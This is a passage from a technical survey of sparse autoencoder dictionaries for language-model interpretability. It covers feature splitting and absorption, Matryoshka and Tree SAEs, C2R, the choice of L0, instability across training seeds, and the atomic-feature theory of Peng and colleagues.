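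Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary can't keep a hierarchy covers only the standard penalty, so it doesn't rule this out. Peng and colleagues' theory sets a maximum number of active latents, equal to the largest number of features that any input needs. If that maximum leaves room for both a pet latent and a dog latent, using both adds no penalty. Nobody knows the right maximum for a real network, and one that is too low would favor merging the pet and dog latents again.

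## What can be done about splitting in practice?

The usual advice is to train dictionaries of several widths and evaluate each one, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of resources. They and others instead train one wide dictionary in a way that keeps its broad latents alongside the narrow ones.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues named the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder after Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and the earliest ones must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. In the main experiment, the researchers chose five nested widths: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all of them:

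$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|x-b_{dec}-\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,d_i\Big\|_2^2$$

Here M is the set of nested widths, f_i is the activation of latent i, and d_i is its decoder direction. The full loss also has a term that revives dead latents. The researchers controlled sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary by token.

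A latent has the same activation at every width, so absorption increases reconstruction error at the smaller widths. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is near the end. If the S latent doesn't activate on "short", the first four reconstructions all lack the S direction, and only the fifth can include it, through the "short" latent.

The earlier pet example shows how the incentives change. Suppose there are now four equally common animals, and each activation is the sum of a pet direction and a direction for the animal, all of length one and at right angles. The dictionary has five latents, and the nested widths are 1 and 5:

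| First latent | Other latents | Error with the first latent | Error with all five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | One for each other animal, one unused | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Pets in general | One for each animal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pets, tilted equally towards all four animals | What distinguishes each animal from the average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

An ordinary autoencoder counts only the error with all five latents, and the three dictionaries tie on that. The sparsity rule then favours the first dictionary, because it needs one active latent per pet instead of two. The nested loss favours a broad latent, but the best broad latent includes some of each animal's direction, so its cosine similarity with the true pet direction is 0.89. This is hedging, and it happens because the first latent is in effect a narrow dictionary. With 100 animals the similarity would be 0.995, so the problem should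 be small for categories with many equally common members.

Bussmann and colleagues tested their Matryoshka autoencoder on artificial data generated from a known tree of features. With 20 latents, it recovered the true directions almost exactly. They also trained dictionaries on a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including names. In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but it also had a latent for female names that fired on both.

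The gains were also large on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where both kinds of dictionary had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | Ordinary BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | | About 50% longer |

The reconstruction is slightly worse, as expected if splitting and absorption help an autoencoder reconstruct activations with few latents. When the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model, it predicted about equally well with either dictionary, especially at higher L0.

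The nested widths protect a parent only from children in later groups. If a parent and its child are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, so the child can absorb the parent as before. More than half of the latents in the Gemma dictionary are in the last group. Bussmann and colleagues tried to avoid these fixed boundaries by drawing new widths at random for each batch, but fixed widths scored slightly better on Gemma.

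### Assigning children to parents

A Matryoshka dictionary doesn't record which narrow latents belong to which broad one. *Tree SAE* introduces an autoencoder that does. It arranges latents in layers and assigns each latent below the top layer a parent in an earlier layer, or none. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent does:

$$f_i^*(x)=\begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent of } i \text{ is active}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

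The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, much as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. If the "short" latent is a child of the "starts with S" latent, it can be active only when its parent is. This protects only the parent-child pairs in the tree, so "short" could still absorb the S direction if its assigned parent were, say, a latent for adjectives.

Nobody knows the right tree in advance, so the method adjusts it during training. It periodically moves dead children to parents that have accumulated a lot of reconstruction error, dividing them so that the smallest error per child is as large as possible. For example, if two parents have accumulated errors of 90 and 30 and there are four children to assign, the first parent gets three and the second gets one. In a four-layer dictionary, this step reduced the share of dead latents in the third layer from about 8% to almost none.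 The main experiments used a setting that improved reconstruction but left more latents dead, and the paper lists dead latents as a limitation.

The researchers tested dictionaries of 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, with an L0 of 32 to 80. Absorption and splitting were about as low as with Matryoshka autoencoders, and reconstruction was better than with either Matryoshka or TopK.

Their work also shows that overlap in firing can easily suggest a false hierarchy. One latent fires on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Three narrower latents fire almost only when it does, but one of them responds to "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the time latent happens to fire weakly. The researchers therefore added a second condition. They trained a probe to recognise the tokens on which the narrower (child) latent fires, then checked whether the decoder directions of the child and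 the broader (parent) latent were both among the five closest to the probe's direction. More pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other autoencoders, although some pairs assigned by the tree failed.

### Penalising latents with similar directions

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, use no hierarchy. They add a penalty on latents that look like fragments of one feature. For each latent i, the method finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and computes

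$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2+\|Z_j\|_2\big)$$

ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, with negative values set to zero. Z_i lists latent i's activations on every token in a batch, and ‖Z_i‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The training loss includes the average of this quantity over all latents.

The square root raises the penalty for dividing a feature. Suppose a feature is present on 25 tokens, always at strength 1. One latent that fires on all of them has a norm of √25 = 5. If two latents split those tokens, one firing on 9 and the other on 16, their norms add up to 3 + 4 = 7. The standard sparsity penalty is 25 in both cases, so it does not discourage the split.

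The factor ρ² limits the penalty to latents with similar directions. Separate latents for pets, dogs and cats, all at right angles, incur no penalty. If the pet latent has split, the dog and cat latents both include the pet direction and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so their penalty is a quarter of the sum of their norms.

Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of norms discourages absorption only when the child has taken over more than a certain share of the parent's direction:

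$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

Here α is the child's share, A is the parent's total squared activation on tokens without the child, and B is the total squared strength of what is specific to the child. In their trained dictionaries, 88% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they tested met this condition, and the median ratio A/B was about 82. For a pair with that ratio, the sum of norms would be lowest if the child kept about a tenth of the parent's direction. The factor ρ² should penalize even this small share, because it reaches zero only when the two directions are at right angles.

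They compared the method, C²R, with several others on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, and the results are averages over five training runs. OrtSAE is an earlier method that directly penalises similar decoder directions.

| Method | Match to the model's original predictions (1 = perfect) | Average cosine with nearest latent | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter |
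|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.33 | 0.191 | 1.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.19 | 0.036 | 1.07 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.10 | 0.082 | 1.06 |
| C²R | 0.963 | 0.10 | 0.066 | 1.04 |

C²R cuts absorption to about a third of the ordinary rate, but Matryoshka cuts it further. Jin and colleagues say C²R's advantage over Matryoshka is better reconstruction, although the difference here is only 0.003. The low cosine similarities are weak evidence that C²R and OrtSAE find better features, because both methods penalise cosine similarity during training.

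The evidence that C²R reduces splitting is also weak. One extra latent for a single letter raises a dictionary's average across the 26 letters by 0.04, and the 95% intervals for all four methods overlap. On Qwen3-8B, a larger model, all four methods had the same average of 1.12.

C²R assumes that latents with similar directions are usually pieces of one feature. If Bricken and colleagues are right that networks contain clusters of distinct features with similar directions, the penalty could merge features that the network keeps separate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk. When they removed the factor ρ², so that the penalty also applied to latents with unrelated directions, the match to the model's predictions fell to 0.844.

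### Choosing L0

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that many dictionaries contain the wrong features because their L0 is too low. They made artificial activations from 50 features at right angles to each other, with an average of 11 present at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, and at an L0 of 5, all of them did.

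The cause resembles hedging, except that the autoencoder has too few active latents instead of too few latents in total. If five active latents have to represent what would normally take 11, each can reduce the error by including parts of features that tend to occur with its own. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the correct directions and the same limit on active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it.

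As in hedging, a latent can also include negative amounts of features that rarely occur with its own feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain some negative "Harry Potter". Most pairs of topics rarely appear together in ordinary text, so this could affect many latents.

To choose L0, they propose training dictionaries at several values and computing the average similarity between decoder directions:

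$$c_{dec}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|$$

where h is the number of latents. If latents contain parts of one another's features, their directions become more similar and the average rises. On the artificial data, it was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probes performed best at around the same point. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

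The measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. In layer 5 of Gemma, c_dec hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values. There may also be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in layer 12 seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. The method requires many training runs, and c_dec would be harder to interpret for OrtSAE or C²R, which directly reduce some of the similarities it measures. Description length doesn't solve the problem of choosing L0, because it compares dictionaries with about the same reconstruction error, and that error changes with L0.

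If researchers change L0 during training, they should start with a high value and lower it. In the artificial data, lowering L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11 produced the right features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

A comparison of two studies suggests that L0 affects splitting as well as mixing, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied. In Bussmann and colleagues' ordinary dictionary, which had an L0 of 40, each letter needed about three latents and the absorption rate was 0.49. Jin and colleagues trained a dictionary of the same type and width on the same layer and text collection, but with an L0 of 100. It needed 1.15 latents per letter, and its absorption rate was 0.19. Other details of training or testing may differ, but a higher L0 seems to prevent most first-letter splitting without any special training.

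### Using an existing dictionary

Most users rely on public dictionaries, and for some models they can choose between several widths and L0s. The best choice depends on the task. A rare concept may have a latent only in a wide dictionary. For a broad property, such as a word's first letter, a narrower dictionary with a higher L0 is a reasonable starting point because absorption tends to be lower. Neither rule is reliable, so testing several dictionaries on labelled examples is worthwhile. Users can also narrow a Matryoshka dictionary by ignoring all but its first few thousand latents.

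Users can also treat several latents as one. This is especially useful in circuit tracing, which maps how units inside a network influence one another and the output. Each unit is a node in the resulting graph, so splitting can make the graph much larger even though the network hasn't changed.

Suppose a researcher traces how a model chooses between "is" and "are" over 300 sentences with plural subjects. In a narrow dictionary, a single plural-noun latent might fire in all 300. A wider dictionary might have ten latents for different kinds of plural noun, each firing in 30 sentences. If each has the same effect as the broad latent when it fires, its average effect over all 300 sentences is a tenth as large. The graph needs ten nodes instead of one, and a cut-off for weak nodes might remove them all. Combining the ten into a single node restores the simpler description.

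The researcher then has to decide which latents belong together. Similar descriptions or decoder directions can suggest a group, but its members may do different things. For example, a single node for Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents would hide how differently they affect the prediction of digits. One check is to switch off each member separately, then the whole group, and compare the effects on the output.

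Grouping doesn't help if the latents themselves are mixtures of features. Such latents are a particular problem for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by increasing or decreasing a latent's activation. If a latent's direction includes parts of dog, cat, bird and fish, increasing it pushes the model towards all four at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that such a combination never occurs in the model's training. They suspect this partly explains the disappointing results of steering with sparse autoencoders.

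Better-separated latents seem to make interventions more precise. In one test, Jin and colleagues started with a classifier trained on biased data, which might learn to recognise nurses by their gender. They removed the latents that represent gender and measured how much the classifier improved at recognising professions. Matryoshka scored 0.117 and C²R 0.105, while an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.035.

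### Going back to neurons

Another option is to use the network's neurons instead of a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, recommend trying neurons first. Their reasons include splitting and absorption, the reconstruction errors of dictionaries, and the cost of training them. A network has a fixed set of neurons, so the results can't depend on a choice of dictionary width.

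People usually object that a behaviour involves too many neurons for anyone to understand. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They estimated each unit's effect on that preference, kept the units with the largest effects as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, and the preference is 0 when every unit is set to its average, a circuit that preserves 3 points has a faithfulness of 0.75.

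About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, about as good as a similar number of latents from sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, which needs about 100 times as many units because the layer's weights have already mixed the neurons together. The researchers suggest that features line up better with neurons because the layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. The results may not hold for more complex behaviour or much wider dictionaries, since the tasks were simple grammatical ones and the Llama comparison used dictionaries only eight times as wide as the activations.

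Neurons also need to be grouped. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in another model using a kind of transcoder. Increasing or decreasing the activations of a whole group changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

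Some groups contain several neurons for much the same thing, including six for "capital". Others contain neurons that match the group's label only loosely. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Using neurons avoids splits caused by a wider dictionary, but a person still has to decide which units make up a concept. Arora and colleagues list finding better ways to group neurons as an open problem.

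### Build in a hierarchy, or leave more room?

Matryoshka autoencoders and Tree SAEs are designed on the assumption that a wide dictionary will lose broad features unless its training protects them. Peng and colleagues' theory suggests that broad features return without this protection if the dictionary is wide enough and can use enough latents at once. The blog post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* similarly attributes mixed features to too few latents or too few active latents.

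Bussmann and colleagues' results seem to favour protecting broad features, since wider dictionaries often did worse on their tests with ordinary training but rarely with Matryoshka training. But they averaged these results over L0s of 40, 80 and 160, in the same layer where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the lowest decoder similarity at an L0 of about 200. Jin and colleagues' main comparison used L0s no higher than 120. If a low L0 causes the loss of broad features, both studies tested ordinary dictionaries under conditions that should make them lose those features.

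More room may not be enough, though. Dorrell's proof leaves the second view possible only for autoencoders without the standard sparsity penalty, such as TopK. A very high L0 also causes false positives.

A direct test would be to train ordinary and Matryoshka dictionaries with an L0 of 200 or more, at widths from tens of thousands to a million latents, and compare their absorption rates. If the ordinary dictionaries match the Matryoshka ones as they grow, a higher L0 and a larger dictionary would be enough to limit absorption. At an L0 of 40 to 100, where most of the evidence lies, Matryoshka is the better choice for anyone who needs general latents, since its reconstruction is only slightly worse.

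## Is there one correct set of features to find?

Someone who needs a latent for one task only has to find a dictionary that works. Mechanistic interpretability began with a larger aim, which was to list the parts that a network really uses. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it passes three tests:

- It is unique, so there is no equally good alternative.
- It is complete, so no feature is missing.
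- It is atomic, so none of its members can be divided into smaller parts.

Leask and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical set of features. Stitching shows that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, because wide ones contain latents with new information. Meta-SAEs suggest that the latents of wide dictionaries are not atomic, because many of them break down into simpler parts. On this evidence a wider dictionary is more complete but less atomic, so Leask and colleagues doubt that training ever larger ones will produce a canonical set, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. They advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task.

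Their evidence is more about the dictionaries than about the network. Stitching shows that each dictionary lacks something a wider one has, but a wide enough dictionary could still be complete. The evidence on atomicity is weaker, since the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained. Their dictionaries did fairly well on uniqueness, as 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same width. Later work with larger dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder found much less agreement.

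### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the initial weights. They then paired the latents of one dictionary with those of the other, one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

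Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Width itself seems to matter, because wider dictionaries also shared a smaller fraction of their latents on Pythia 160M. This fraction rose with longer training and fell when more latents could be active at once. It was also higher for dictionaries trained with the standard sparsity penalty than for TopK ones, which helps explain the high figure from Leask and colleagues.

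Training more dictionaries reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activations with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss latents that a person would want to know about. But interpretability is weak evidence that a latent matches something in the network. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

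Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local minima in the loss, which make the result of training depend on where it starts. They recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than as a universal list of the features a model truly uses. That is sensible advice for users, but the experiment does not rule out a correct list that is hard to find. The gain from longer training gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

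### The same space with different axes

Two dictionaries can also reconstruct the same activation with different latents. Suppose three latents in one dictionary have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another have the directions (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Within each set, the directions are perpendicular and have length one. Both sets reconstruct the activation (1, 1, 1) exactly, with all three latents at strength 1. But the highest cosine similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7, no latents count as shared.

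Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They trained 96 TopK dictionaries from different seeds, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, meaning a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

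The latents that rarely reappeared were also less important to the reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The runs therefore share the latents that contribute most. These are averages over all tokens, though, so they barely reflect a rare feature that matters a great deal on the few tokens where it occurs.

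The unstable directions from different runs occupied much the same limited part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs find the same region but different axes within it. Some overlap is unavoidable, because these regions have an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and two spaces that large must overlap. The explanation is still plausible, particularly for features with several dimensions, where no choice of axes is obviously better than another.

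If inputs are sparse, so that features sometimes occur without each other, the data can favour one set of directions over all its rotations. In the example above, suppose that the activation (1, 0, 0) also occurs. One latent of the first dictionary reconstructs it exactly. The second dictionary would need strengths of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, but latents cannot have negative activations. The best-developed argument that a correct list of features exists starts from this observation.

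### The atomic theory

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues set out a theory in which networks have a fixed list of "atomic" features. They derive it from one postulate, an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis:

$$f(x)=A\,z(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here f(x) is the network's representation of input x. The columns of A are M unit vectors, one per feature, and z(x) lists the strength of each feature. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero on any input.

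The postulate also requires that the directions do not imitate one another. For any list of strengths v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

$$\|Av\|_2\ge\gamma\,\|v\|_2$$

where γ is a fixed positive number. The limit is 2K because the difference between two inputs with K features each can involve up to 2K features. The condition ensures that inputs with different features have different representations.

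The first theorem concerns a rival dictionary with m directions, at most k of them active, that also reproduces every representation exactly and obeys the same kind of condition. It assumes that every set of K features occurs together, at varied enough strengths. Then:

- The rival cannot use fewer active directions, so k is at least K.
- If m = M and k = K, the rival is the same dictionary in a different order.
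- If m is smaller than M, then k must be at least 2K.

The proof is easiest to follow with K = 2. Inputs that contain only features 1 and 2 cover part of a plane. The rival dictionary represents each of these inputs with two of its own directions, and it has only finitely many pairs. A finite number of lines cannot cover that part of the plane, so one of the rival's pairs must span the plane. Another pair must likewise span the plane of features 1 and 3. The two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1. The two pairs must share a direction along that line, so the rival dictionary contains feature 1. Repeating the argument recovers every feature.

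Peng and colleagues prove the result for smaller dictionaries with a counting argument. They link each atomic direction to the directions in the rival dictionary that are required to build it. If fewer than 2K active rival directions are always enough, each atomic direction can be paired with a different rival direction. The rival dictionary must then have at least M directions, so it cannot be smaller.

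The assumption that every combination occurs is very strong. "Comma" never occurs without "punctuation mark", and no token is both a comma and a period. The earlier example of three colours and three shapes also violates the assumption, because no object is both red and blue. In that example, representing objects with latents for combinations takes fewer active latents than using the "true" features, which would be impossible if the theorem's assumption held. The theorem therefore does not apply to hierarchies or mutually exclusive categories, which provide much of the evidence for splitting and composition.

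### Recovering the most common features first

Real dictionaries are also too small to hold every feature, and they reconstruct activations imperfectly. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, deals with this case. Let p_i be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and rank the features from most to least common. T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features ranked below the top m. A dictionary of m latents recovers feature i if

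$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that one latent points in nearly the same direction as the feature, and that its activations, above some threshold, nearly match the feature's occurrences. The theorem assumes that the dictionary may use K active latents, that its error is within a fixed factor of the best possible, and that no feature always accompanies another.

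The proof has four steps:

1. A dictionary made of the m most common features makes errors only when a rarer feature is present. Its average error is therefore at most K × T(m).
2. The trained dictionary's error is at most a fixed multiple of this, so it must reconstruct mixtures of common features well.
3. To reconstruct all mixtures of a given K features well, it must have K latents that span almost the same space as those features.
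4. Comparing sets of features that have only one member in common isolates the latent for that feature, as in the first proof.

The theorem predicts that a small dictionary will contain some of the most common features and that larger dictionaries will keep them while adding rarer ones. This would explain why dictionaries vary even if there is one correct list of features.

The theorem's guarantee is very weak, though. If the frequencies fall as the square of the rank, the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of m. Going from 512 to 131,072 latents multiplies the width by 256 but the guaranteed number of features by only 16. Working through the proof with K = 32 also gives a constant C above 10^3000, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any dictionary anyone could train. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and their simulated dictionaries recovered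 far more features than it requires. The theorem gives a reason to look for a pattern but doesn't predict how strong it should be.

A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies. It considers families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. Let p_i now be the share of inputs that contain family i, and let T(n) be the sum of these shares for the families ranked below the top n. A dictionary recovers when all three features of family i are present if

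$$p_i\ge C\,T(\lfloor m/3\rfloor)$$

The width is divided by three because each family needs three latents.

This theorem covers activations but not directions, because directions in a hierarchy are not unique. A dog latent can contain less of the pet direction if the pet latent fires more strongly on dogs to compensate, and both latents still fire on the right inputs. In absorption, the opposite happens: the dog latent takes over some of the pet direction, and the pet latent fires less. The theorem rules out absorption by assuming that the child feature (dog) is sometimes stronger than the parent (pet), in which case the pet latent would need a negative activation. It also assumes that the dictionary may use enough active latents for both parent and child.

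### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK dictionaries on embeddings of about 90 million texts, doubling the width repeatedly from 512 to 131,072.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will have matches in every larger one. The researchers matched latents one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also trained a second Gemini dictionary at three widths, with a different seed:

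| Width | Gemini latents matched in the second dictionary of the same width | Gemini latents matched in every wider dictionary | Nemotron latents matched in every wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

At a width of 32,768, changing only the seed leaves almost half of the latents without a match, and moving to wider dictionaries leaves only a few more unmatched. Most of the failures at that width may therefore come from variation between training runs. At 512 latents, moving to wider dictionaries has a much larger effect than changing the seed, which makes little difference. The rows are not fully comparable, because a latent in the smallest dictionary needs a match in eight wider ones, while a latent in the dictionary of 32,768 needs a match in only two.

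Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts. At widths of 16,384 and above, a randomly chosen persistent latent fired more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in about 80% to 92% of comparisons.

Another prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts will share latents for features common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Depending on the pair of collections, between 26% and 59% of the latents matched. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%. This is a weak comparison because principal components are known to change with the data. It shows that not every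 method produces this much agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement requires atomic features.

The earlier result, that the two largest dictionaries recover parents and children best, comes from labelled examples. For word prefixes, the researchers used half of a set of 200,000 English words to find the single latent that best detected each one-letter and two-letter prefix, then measured that latent's F1 score on the other half.

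They also searched the widest Gemini dictionary for pairs of latents in which one usually fires when the other does but also fires on many other inputs. They found 114,762 pairs, including chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns, so broad latents can survive in a wide dictionary. However, a pair qualified if the broader latent fired on a little over 70% of the narrower one's inputs, so many of the broader latents could still miss some inputs they should fire on.

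### How the "a" latent disappears and returns

The most surprising prediction is that a parent latent lost to splitting will return if the dictionary keeps growing. The clearest example is the property of starting with the letter "a". At each width, Peng and colleagues took the latent that best detects it and measured its recall on words with particular two-letter prefixes:

| Width | Active latents | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words | "ah" words |
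|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At a width of 2,048, the "a" latent misses about three-quarters of the "ab" words, and a separate "ab" latent detects 87% of them. At 131,072, "ab", "ap" and "as" still have separate latents, but the "a" latent also detects nearly all of these words.

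In the earlier pet example, separate dog and cat latents likewise replace the broad latent. The broad latent can return once the dictionary has room for a third latent and is allowed to use two at once. Peng and colleagues call the mixed latents of smaller dictionaries "molecules" because they combine several atomic directions.

But the widest dictionary in the table also has four times as many active latents per input. When the researchers gave smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting, which agrees with the evidence that a low L0 produces mixed latents.

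This result supports their diagnosis of splitting, but it weakens the evidence that parents return because dictionaries grow. The runs with constant L0 never lost the parent, and they went from a width of 512 to 4,096, skipping 2,048, where the loss had been clear. The experiments did not include a dictionary of 131,072 latents with only 32 active. If its "a" latent still missed most "ab" words, the higher L0 would explain the recovery, whereas if it detected them, width alone would be enough.

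A higher L0 also doesn't improve every measure. With 128 active latents, the share of Gemini latents at width 4,096 that persisted in all wider dictionaries fell from 72.6% to 58.7%, and the share for Nemotron fell from 69.4% to 63.6%. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries with more active latents also agreed less across seeds. If tight sparsity alone kept dictionaries from finding the correct features, loosening it should have made them more alike. These dictionaries may instead have exceeded the right L0, but this is hard to check without knowing the right value.

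### Which latents are the smaller parts?

The atomic theory reverses the usual account of wide dictionaries. Leask and colleagues found that latents from a wide dictionary break down into parts that resemble latents from a narrow one. Peng and colleagues instead broke down latents from narrow dictionaries into parts from the widest one.

In their example, a latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They rebuilt its direction from 17 directions in the widest dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. The main components are separate latents for the word "transform", the film franchise, electrical transformers and change in general. Such a close match is unlikely to be chance, since the best 17 out of 131,072 random directions would account for only about a tenth of the original.

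Both decompositions can succeed because they only test whether one set of directions can be written as sums of another. If "blue square" is the sum of "blue" and "square", then "blue" is equally the sum of "blue square" and a negative amount of "square", so the algebra does not determine which latent is the smaller part. Peng and colleagues also treat the latents of their widest dictionary as atoms, so the decompositions can't show that those latents are indivisible.

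They do offer a way to reconcile the two results. A wide dictionary with a low L0 should contain latents that combine a parent feature with a child feature, and a meta-SAE could then separate the two. They interpret the cluster of San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, with the Alcatraz and Presidio latents sharing a direction for the area. If this is right, such latents should become less similar when the dictionary has enough width and enough active latents. The median cosine similarity of the Gemini latents that detect prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, and L0 also doubled between those two dictionaries. Repeating this measurement on a language model, using a dictionary with a much higher L0, would directly test the explanation for the San Francisco latents.

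### When a split latent counts as a match

The figure of about 70% for persistent latents depends on what counts as a match. In the pet example, the broad latent points along 2p + d + c, and the dog latent that replaces it points along p + d. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{2+1}{\sqrt6\,\sqrt2}\approx0.87$$

This is well above 0.7, so one-to-one matching would pair the broad latent with the dog latent and count the broad latent as persistent, even though it has split.

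More children do not remove the problem. If a parent has n equally common children, and the shared part of the activation is as long as each child's own part, the cosine similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+1/n}{2}}$$

It falls to 0.79 for four children and approaches 0.71 as the number of children grows, so it never drops below the threshold. A child fails to match only if its own part is sufficiently longer than its shared part.

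The prefix latents show a different error. The "ab" latent at width 2,048 consists mostly of its own part, and its cosine similarity with the old "a" latent is probably only about 0.4, so it would not count as a match. But the "a" latents at widths 512 and 2,048 have a cosine similarity of about 0.84, judging by their main components, so the older one would count as persistent even though its successor misses three-quarters of the "ab" words. As Suvorikova and colleagues proved, latents can agree in direction and still fire on different inputs.

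Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation of their activations. At a width of 4,096, this reduced the persistent share to 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. These figures are more informative about splitting, although a child latent that activates on about half of its parent's inputs could still count as a match.

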